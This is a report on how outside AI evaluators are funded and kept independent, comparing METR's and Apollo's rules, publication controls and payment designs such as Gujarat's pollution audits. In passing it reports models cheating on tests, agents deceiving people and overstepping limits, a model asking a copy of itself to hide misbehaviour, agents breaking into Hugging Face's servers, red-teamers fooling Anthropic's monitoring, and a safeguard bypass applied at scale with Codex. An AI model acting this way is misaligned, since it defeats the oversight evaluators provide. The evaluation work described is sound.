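Outside funding also doesn't give the developer's staff time to support a review. Someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and monitor sensitive access, and Charnock and colleagues note that the people with the right experience may not have the time. They suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation, a practice from other industries that would cost these companies little. Brundage and colleagues also found that access remains largely at the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks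 before launch.

Money matters before a test begins. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that its tasks could not reliably measure the longest jobs the model might be able to do. When METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, its estimate was 71 hours, but the range ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's own test scores to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A larger collection of long tasks would have helped, but someone would have had to fund and build it months earlier.

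Well-funded groups can also run short of people. METR did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it had limited capacity, and more money would have helped only if METR could find enough qualified staff. METR credits its recent hiring to donors' support and strong interest from candidates.

Money limits outside review more for models that anyone can download than for unreleased ones, because no developer controls the timetable. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2025 without involving either company. An evaluator with a larger budget can run more tests, test for longer and retrain the model to look for hidden abilities. Money is also a bigger limit for volunteers, who may be unable to afford even a few days with a model that is already public.

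### Why testing has become more expensive

Evaluators used to test many models by asking questions and marking the answers. AI agents can work for hours, using tools and correcting their mistakes, so testers have to build an environment for them to work in. A hacking test may need a simulated company network with computers, passwords and planted weaknesses. The agent also needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it try again. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) warns that a poor harness can make a capable model look weak.

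Using the models has also become more expensive. In a hacking test that OpenAI cites, UK AISI increased the budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. At $10 per million tokens, the cost of one attempt would rise from $100 to $1,000. A tester who could afford only the smaller budget would have underestimated what the model could do.

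A single attempt is weak evidence of what a model can do, because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time. If it succeeds in five out of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. At $1,000 an attempt, the 90 extra attempts would raise the cost of testing one task from $10,000 to $100,000.

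OpenAI also wants evaluators to report the expected cost of each success:

**Expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate**

OpenAI argues that the expected cost of a success can describe a model's danger better than its success rate alone. A 5% success rate may look harmless, but if each attempt costs $1,000, an attacker can expect a success for every $20,000 spent, which a criminal group might be able to afford.

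Longer tasks also make human comparisons more expensive. METR's task-length estimates are based on how long people take to do the same tasks. In November 2025, METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours and 42 minutes. Seven months later, its standard method gave about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. If three people each did 50 tasks of those lengths at $100 an hour, the bill would rise from about $40,000 to about $170,000. METR has also simulated working with models that can complete 200-hour tasks, and one human attempt at such a task would cost $20,000 at the same rate.

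These prices are illustrative. Developers often supply the tokens for tests of their own models, so the evaluator may pay mainly for staff. Groups can also share tools. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it. Sharing tasks is riskier because future models may learn the answers to published tasks, so evaluators who want reliable results have to keep building new ones.

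### Can AI agents do the testing?

AI agents can already do some of this work. UK AISI's experts found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that applied the attack to one request after another and kept it working through long conversations. This saved the experts some programming and left them more time to work on the attack itself.

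This division of labour fits what METR found inside AI companies in early 2026. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided their progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Building a test environment is mostly software work of this kind, while red-teaming relies heavily on the skills the agents lacked most. Models have improved since then, so the gap may already be smaller.

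Developers still bring in people for the harder work. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its researchers had spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and had disabled or fooled some of the company's monitoring with modest effort. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and another from Redwood Research had spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Two experts working full-time for three weeks put in about 240 hours, a small fraction of the labour in a large red-teaming exercise.

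AI agents also create more work for experts. When METR evaluated GPT-5.4, the first results suggested that the model could handle tasks about 13 hours long. People then reviewed its successes, found it had cheated on some, and cut the estimate to about six hours.

Spot checks may not be enough. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 tests and the tested model cheats in ten of them. Reading every transcript at 20 minutes each would take an expert about 333 hours. Reading a random 50 would take less than 17 hours, but the expert would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing all ten cases.

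A second AI model could read all 1,000 transcripts and pass the suspicious ones to a person, which would save a great deal of time if the second model were reliable. But METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to finish it. OpenAI also told METR about attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A model is therefore a poor choice as the only checker of its own transcripts, though a different model may share some of its weaknesses.

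How much expert time a testing agent saves depends on how easily an expert can check its result. If the agent reports an attack that gets past a safeguard, an expert can try the attack in a few minutes. If it reports that the safeguard held, the expert has to find out what the agent tried, whether it stopped too early and which methods it missed. That may take nearly as long as doing the test.

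## Does refusing payment keep reviewers independent?

Lack of access limits outside reviews more often than lack of money does, so an evaluator can refuse a developer's fee and still need the developer's cooperation. That dependence can lead to capture, where a reviewer's judgement or choice of questions shifts to favour the company under review. Refusing payment removes the most obvious cause of capture but leaves several others. Critics of METR, which takes no money from AI companies, mostly complain about these other causes.

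### Eight routes to capture

Fees are the simplest way for reviewers to lose their independence. An evaluator that earns equal fees from three developers loses a third of its income if it angers one of them. The hope of another contract creates pressure even if nobody offers a bribe and the developer promises to pay whatever the result. Anthropic has acknowledged this problem in its own case. It is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). An evaluator that charges nothing avoids the pressure that comes from fees.

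Reviewers who refuse payment still depend on the developer for access, because it decides who sees its next model. Suppose an evaluator hopes to do ten more reviews, and a harsh report would lower its chance of being invited to each from 90% to 60%. It would lose three reviews on average, whether or not the developer pays for them. An organisation founded to reduce the risks of AI may mind this more than a commercial firm, which could look for clients in another industry.

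Reviewers who are barred from taking cash can also still accept free computing. METR uses free tokens from developers for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a group used 10 billion free tokens a year, replacing them at $10 per million would cost $100,000. METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, could afford that, but two or three academics probably couldn't. Refusing fees might make them need free tokens more.

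The hope of a job at an AI company can influence individual evaluators even if their employer takes no money from the company. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR in autumn 2026 was in talks with the company about a job. If refusing fees keeps salaries low at an evaluation organisation, offers from AI companies become more tempting to its staff.

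An evaluator that owns shares in a developer has a direct financial interest in a favourable report, even if it refuses payment for the review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a condition that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A competitor's stake in the evaluator can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, it could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman, who raises this case, notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

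Friendships are harder to measure than payments. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. People find it hard to be blunt about a friend's work, even when they review it unpaid, though the comparison doesn't show that anyone at METR softened a finding.

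An evaluator that refuses fees depends more on donors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. A donor with AI shares may prefer reassuring findings. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics object to evaluators' close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of the movement's donors give heavily to work on catastrophic risks from AI, and they may find alarming results more persuasive than reassuring ones. An evaluator with both kinds of donor could face pressure in opposite directions, which is probably safer than relying on either kind alone.

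The last route is a contract that gives the developer control over publication. The developer can then silence an evaluator it has never paid.

### The case for taking no money

If OpenAI stopped working with METR, METR's staff would still get their salaries. They could study other companies' models, or models that anyone can download. A firm that depended on OpenAI's fees might have to lay off staff. This is the best argument for METR's policy, because it concerns what happens after a serious disagreement, when independence matters most.

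The policy is also easy for outsiders to understand. Readers can't tell whether a fee changed the wording of a report, and if the evaluator accepts no fees, they don't have to trust that it didn't. METR adds that independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising, which may not be what a client would pay for.

There is some evidence from outside AI that the source of payment matters. In the laboratory game run by Bravo and colleagues, reviewers who earned the same as authors were too generous to them. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when factories no longer chose or paid them. Under METR's policy, developers don't pay it, but unlike the factories in Gujarat, they still choose whether to let it in.

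### The case for charging

Apollo Research generally charges for its work because it wants AI evaluation to become a lasting industry. Donations can stop, and a system that relies on them lets a few foundations decide which evaluators exist. Companies that profit from AI could reasonably pay to have it checked, as other companies pay for financial audits.

Fees can also make an evaluator less dependent on any single funder. An evaluator with ten equal clients loses 10% of its income if one leaves, whereas one that gets half its money from a foundation loses 50% if the foundation changes its priorities. A fee is easier to disclose than a friendship or the hope of future benefit. The evaluator can publish the amount, explain what the developer bought and state that the payment did not depend on the result.

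Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a specialist in those models can't easily find ten clients. Apollo refuses work where payment depends on the outcome, which stops a developer from paying extra for a favourable verdict, but a disappointed developer can still hire someone else for the next model. Apollo doesn't see fees as a permanent solution, and says other mechanisms may be promising once the field has matured.

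### METR's and Apollo's rules

| Issue | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | Takes none | Generally asks for fair market value |
| Pay that depends on the result | Does not arise | Refuses it |
| Grants or investments from developers | Takes no funding from AI companies | Refuses them from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
| Donations from developers' employees | Refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction | No published rule |
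| Free model use | Accepts it | No published rule |
| Staff with a financial interest | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Removes the person from that evaluation |
| Work that would misrepresent its findings | Aims for accurate and impartial assessments | Refuses it |

Apollo has published only some details of its policy, so it may have rules on the issues marked as unpublished. Going by what has been published, METR is stricter about where the organisation's money comes from, while Apollo is stricter about individuals who stand to gain. An employee who owns stock in a developer has a financial interest under Apollo's rule, but it's less clear whether someone in early talks about a job does.

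METR uses a broader test for its staff. Bak-Coleman quotes it as telling them to write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading them. This could catch a close friendship or a job application that a list of financial interests would miss. But METR applies the test to itself, which is a weakness. Bak-Coleman thinks the wider network of donors and former company employees fails the test, and asks how people would feel if evaluators had a similar relationship with BP and Shell. Many people would be suspicious, but that wouldn't show whether a particular report was accurate.

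In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose but can make a profit and take investors. Apollo's published rules exclude investment from organisations it evaluates, but they don't mention investors who own shares in those organisations. The concern about METR's donors could therefore also apply to Apollo's investors.

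The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to set common rules in a standard called AEF-1. A developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts. But the checklist covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Someone who is waiting for a job offer or who left the developer a month earlier could correctly answer "no". Bak-Coleman compares this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

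This gap has already mattered. Bak-Coleman identifies a contributor to METR's 2026 review of four companies who had worked at one of them, OpenAI, before joining METR. The report's checklist did not show this earlier job. METR itself apparently disclosed the later job talks with Anthropic, so readers could take them into account even though the checklist answer was "no". Disclosure is probably better than a ban in many of these cases, because people who have worked inside a developer know where problems are likely to be, and four years of job history would take only a few lines to disclose.

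### What METR agreed with four companies

The best evidence about reviewers' dependence on companies for access comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which explains the terms of its own pilot review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR also wrote a public report about all four.

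The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR said the pilot gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than previous outside evaluations.

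But METR also said that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the release of non-public information. Silent exits could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join a review, two have serious problems and one of those two leaves. The published report would cover nine companies, and the share with serious problems would fall from 20% to 11%. METR's four named participants stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left.

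Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR explicitly mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called that judgement subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any mention. This may not matter much to a reader who wants only METR's overall verdict, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to check how METR reached it or use the evidence for another purpose.

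METR was then unusually frank about why it accepted these terms. It needs strong working relationships with companies, and this affected both the design of the pilot, including the offer of a silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

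METR's admission is strong evidence that dependence on access can influence an evaluator that takes no fees. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, since the admission could reduce trust in its report. The admission is much weaker evidence that the report was wrong, because METR stands by its claims and conclusions, and any careful organisation would leave out a claim it couldn't defend.

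Evaluators may demand more evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones. Suppose they have ten of each, all equally well supported, and publish nine flattering claims but only six unflattering ones. The report would be too favourable even if every published claim were true. The lack of comparisons between companies also makes the report less useful to a regulator, who would want to know which company had the weakest safeguards when deciding which to inspect first. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and to the public.

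### Who can stop a report

OpenAI requires outside testers to get its written approval before they publish, and says it does this to protect confidential information and make sure reports are factually accurate. It also says it tries to enable publication, and points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after its review.

A company has two sensible reasons to want some control over a tester's report. It will share more if it knows that the tester won't reveal how an unreleased model works, and outsiders can misunderstand an internal system. But neither requires control over the whole report. In the four-company pilot, the companies could protect non-public information and comment on errors without the right to approve the conclusions.

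Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, outputs from an unreleased model are confidential, but "unreleased" refers to the model's status on the proposed publication date. A tester who waits for the launch may therefore have less to keep confidential. One excerpt still requires approval for any publication, while another exempts non-commercial research on the public version. Under the second excerpt, most other confidentiality obligations end after two years, except for trade secrets. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times, so a warning about it would be of little use to the public.

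The published excerpts contain no exception for assessors who decline OpenAI's compensation. METR's recent work is clearer evidence that control over publication is separate from payment, because METR took no company funding for any of the reviews in the table.

| METR's review, by publication date in 2026 | Could the company block the report? | Could the company remove information? |
|---|---|---|
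| Four-company pilot, May | No | Yes, non-public information about itself |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Yes, if conclusions rested on non-public information | Yes, through the approval process |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October | Yes | Yes, any part |
| AI research and development at Anthropic, November | METR could share its main conclusions freely | Yes, non-public information |

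METR was paid nothing for any of these reviews, yet the terms changed from one to the next and didn't steadily improve. OpenAI had no right to approve the pilot report in May, but in June it could block parts of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Pay therefore can't explain the differences, which depended on what METR and each company had agreed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's review. The veto may still have mattered, since people sometimes soften a draft before they show it to someone who can reject it.

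Anthropic had by then offered METR broader terms. Six METR employees began working inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace and can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be operationally as well as financially independent, but a team that works in the company's offices on its computers can't be completely independent.

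The first results show that redaction can matter a great deal even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

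In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This suggests that the new access had not made METR unwilling to criticise Anthropic. But readers can't check much of the evidence, so they have to trust METR's interpretation. METR's friendships, donors and job talks therefore matter more than they would if the evidence were public.

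Confidentiality also affects what evaluators say outside their reports. METR tells staff to base comments about AI labs only on public information and to avoid sweeping statements about them except in official communication. Staff may say that a company's safety policy lacks a particular component, but shouldn't say that no company is close to doing a certain task. Such rules prevent accidental leaks, since even denying that METR has access to a model can reveal information. As a result, the outsiders who know most about a company may be less free to talk about it than a volunteer who has only used its public chatbot.

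### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on the developer's employees, who know which documents exist and which problems their managers have noticed. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

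OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to their letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

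The public evidence can't settle who is right. A company may reasonably dismiss someone who shares secrets with an outside investigator who has no permission to see them. It would be much more worrying if OpenAI had punished an employee for giving METR information it needed. METR had already published its detailed report on the incident in late August, so the dismissals did not prevent it.

The dismissals could still make later investigations harder. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissals had chilled the company's culture of open disagreement about safety. METR can't protect an OpenAI employee's job by refusing OpenAI's money. Even if OpenAI's decision was justified, an employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong may decide to answer METR's questions briefly and volunteer nothing.

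### Which ties remain without a fee

An unpaid reviewer's independence depends mainly on whether they need special access. The table compares a volunteer who tests a public model, an evaluator paid by donors to test unreleased models, and one paid by the developer to do the same work.

| Possible influence | Volunteer, public model | Donor-funded evaluator, unreleased model | Developer-paid evaluator, unreleased model |
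|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | No | No | Yes |
| Need for special access | No, though the company can suspend an account | Yes | Yes |
| Free computing | Only if the volunteer accepts credits | Often | Often |
| Hopes of a job | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Equity and friendships | Possible | Possible, unless rules exclude them | Possible, unless rules exclude them |
| Donors' interests | No | Yes | Only if it also has donors |
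| Control over publication | Usually no | Often | Often |

Refusing a fee removes the developer's direct influence over an evaluator's income, which is a real gain, but it adds or increases dependence on donors. The evaluator still needs access and faces the same terms of publication. Refusing a fee also has no reliable effect on the evaluator's job hopes, equity or friendships.

Volunteers have far fewer ties but much less access. Someone who compares a public chatbot's answers in English and Farsi can publish the results right away without asking the company. No volunteer could have studied the AI agents inside four companies, as METR did, without those companies' agreement. When a review depends on that kind of access, readers learn more from knowing who could block or redact the report than from knowing that the evaluator worked for free.

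## How could reviewers be paid without being captured?

The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment in which they changed who chose the auditors and who paid them, then checked whether the auditors told the truth.

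### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Under the old system, the factory picked the auditor and paid the fee. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the job to someone more lenient.

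The system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off anyone who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Given how little factories paid, some auditors were probably making up their readings.

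The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, which the researchers call back-checks.
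- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, compared with 59% in back-checks. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the scheme.

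Pollution from the factories also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. The estimated drop shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, although they think those readings are genuine. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for the worst polluters.

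The experiment can't isolate the effect of each part of the new system, because every factory in the treatment group got all the parts. The accuracy bonus may have mattered, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped just as it began. Other evidence tentatively suggests that back-checks had their own effect. Audit firms reported more accurately at factories under the old system when one of their clients had recently been back-checked. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. If a factory can still choose its auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when a pool pays the fee. If the fee is too low, a randomly assigned auditor may skip the measurements. An AI scheme that copied only the central pool might therefore not produce the same result.

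The money in the pool was raised for the study and apparently didn't come from the factories. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors directly, but not how a pool works when those companies finance it.

AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in two other ways. First, AI developers can often refuse an evaluator without penalty, whereas Gujarat could close a factory that failed to submit an audit. Even so, about 30% of the factories in the study didn't submit one. Second, pollution is easier to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If a second team repeated 20% of an evaluator's tests and got different results, the reason might be chance or a better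 test setup rather than dishonesty.

### Six ways to pay

The table compares six designs. The costs come from proposals, existing budgets and one worked example, so they indicate scale but are not prices for the same work.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | Cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Developers, voluntarily | The fund | About $10 million to $50 million per company a year in one proposal | Companies steer the fund or leave it |
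| Statutory levy | Developers, by law | A public body or a fund set up by law | The same, if the rate is the same | Lobbying over the rate and political control of the money |
| Government evaluators | Taxpayers | The government | £360 million for UK AISI over an unstated period; $11 million a year for CAISI | Secrecy, political pressure and low salaries |
| Donor grants | Foundations and individuals | The donor picks the group, which picks its projects | About $71 million in new commitments to METR in six months | Donors leave or have interests of their own |
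| Retainers and bounties | A fund, an institute or a developer | Whoever holds the contracts | About $730,000 a year for 40 part-time experts | Whoever pays can drop awkward experts |
| Fees with rotation | The developer | The developer, with a time limit | Negotiated | The next auditor also wants to please clients |

### Pooled funding and levies

The most detailed pooled funding scheme is Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie's, published in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Leading AI companies would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI.

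Koivula and Tlaie put the capital spending of top companies at $19 billion to $100 billion each. 0.05% of that is $9.5 million to $50 million, which they round to $10 million to $50 million. Five companies in that range would together owe between $47.5 million and $250 million. The biggest spenders have since passed $100 billion a year, so the upper figure is out of date. A company that spends $200 billion would owe $100 million.

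Even the smallest contribution, $9.5 million, would cover salaries for about 24 projects the size of Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, at about $390,000 each. It would not also cover computing or administration for that many projects.

Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge. It covers long-lasting purchases such as chips and data centres. A developer that rents computers from a cloud provider records most of that cost elsewhere, so it could pay much less than Google for an equally dangerous model. Google would also have to separate its AI spending from the data centres it uses for email and video. A charge based on the computing power a company uses for its models would be fairer, if companies reported it honestly.

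The more serious objection is that the industry could steer the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, to bring the founders together and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. They also suggest a list of approved evaluation methods. A company that influenced the list could keep awkward tests off it without interfering in any review.

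Companies could also threaten to leave the fund. If five companies each paid $50 million and one left, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. That is a smaller proportion than an evaluator loses when its only client leaves, and no single evaluator would bear the whole loss. But the fund's managers would still have a reason to keep the companies happy.

Paying evaluators from an independent fund doesn't guarantee them access to models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers currently decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, based on what they think will produce meaningful results. A fund could pay an excellent evaluator to review a model, but the developer could still refuse to share it, just as it can with evaluators who take no money from developers. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that assessors need enough access, and suggest secure test environments to protect company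 secrets. They also want sanctions for companies that retaliate and a protected channel for reporting interference. A voluntary fund could go further by requiring companies to agree, when they join, to admit whichever qualified evaluator it assigns.

A statutory levy would legally require companies to pay, so they couldn't leave, or save money by staying out while their competitors paid for the checking. But lawmakers would have to agree on a rate, and a later government could cut it or use the money for something else. A levy in one country might also miss developers based abroad, unless it applied to every company that sold its models in that country.

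The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something between a levy and a fund. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, funded by a fee that companies opt in to. This comes closest to the Gujarat design, because companies would neither choose nor directly pay their auditors. Its weakness is that joining is optional, and companies with something to hide have the most reason to stay out. The government would therefore need to reward companies for joining or penalize them for refusing.

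In their proposal, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under government oversight, partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A levy that went straight to an agency could have the same problem.

### Governments and donors

Governments can also employ evaluators directly. The developer then has no say over their salaries, and an institute can build up skills over many years. Pay is a problem because AI companies offer far more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests a federally funded research centre, which could recruit more competitively than an ordinary government office. Each expert would cost more, but a cheaper institute would be of little value if it couldn't hire people who understand the models.

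In the United States, government evaluators also have to negotiate for time. Under an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, the government asks for a month of access to advanced models before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is still longer than most outside tests whose length has been published, but the review framework is voluntary.

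The framework was also confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. A government evaluator may take no company money, but the public can't tell whether its standards are strict if they are secret. The government may also want a domestic company to succeed, or want to use the model itself.

Donor grants avoid company fees and government control, but leave evaluators dependent on their donors. The Decoder reported that Brundage's nonprofit AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible, since an employee who worries about safety may have few other ways to help. But an employee may also own company shares, and METR refuses such donations. Grants are probably best for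 starting new evaluators and studying questions that no company or government wants to pay for.

### Retainers, bounties and rotation

A retainer, a regular payment for being available, and a bounty can make up for each other's weaknesses. The retainer pays for careful work that finds nothing, while the bounty gives the expert a reason to keep looking. Suppose an institute pays 40 experts $1,000 a month each for ten hours of work and offers ten bounties a year of $25,000 each. It would spend $480,000 a year on retainers and up to $250,000 on bounties, or up to $730,000 before administration. It would get 4,800 hours, close to the total that outside testers spent on GPT-5.

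The bounties should be large enough to draw effort towards important systems, since Google's higher rewards increased the number of high-value reports more than the total number. But a bounty still rewards experts more for finding problems than for finding none. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat rewarded auditors for correct reports, including reports that a factory was clean. An AI institute could pay a similar bonus and check accuracy by having a second team repeat some of each expert's tests, though this would work only for tests with a fairly clear answer.

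This design fails if the developer holds the contracts, because the developer can quietly decline to renew the contract of an expert who causes trouble. A public institute or a pooled fund could offer longer contracts and publish its reasons for ending them. Either would also need staff to run the scheme, and in Biology Open's pilot only about a third of the cost was payment to reviewers.

Mandatory rotation is the smallest change to the present system. The developer still chooses and pays its evaluator, but must switch after a set number of years. Koivula and Tlaie would add rotation to their fund and compare it with the rules for UK-listed companies. The argument is that an auditor who will soon leave has less to gain from pleasing the client, and the next auditor may expose anything the first one missed.

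Gujarat's old system shows the risk of relying on rotation alone. Auditors had to leave a factory after three years, but they still needed work from other factories, and a reputation for leniency helped them get it. An AI evaluator who has to leave OpenAI will probably want to work for Google next. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory rotation for financial auditors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, but that the reform did not become law.

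Rotation also loses the knowledge reviewers have built up. A team may need months to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models, and there are few qualified teams to replace it. With only three suitable firms, a developer would soon return to one it had used before. Random assignment works better with so few firms, because a harsh report doesn't change any firm's chance of getting the next job. The draw would have to be separate for each speciality, since a biology team can't easily take over a hacking test.

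### Insurers and business customers

Some pressure for honest audits could come from people who would lose money if an audit were wrong. Fortune also reports Brundage's view that large businesses may demand audits before buying AI models, and that insurers could require them before covering AI developers or their customers.

Boiler inspection offers an old precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe this association as the origin of the TÜV inspection bodies. An inspector that also insures a boiler has to pay if it misses a fault and the boiler fails. An AI auditor working for an insurer would be in a similar position, and the insurer would choose the auditor.

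But an insurer cares mainly about losses it might have to cover, so it has little reason to investigate harm that never leads to a claim, such as false information about people who can't afford to sue. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that the worst AI risks could affect the whole world at once, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion disaster from a $200 billion one.

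### Who chooses under the new rules?

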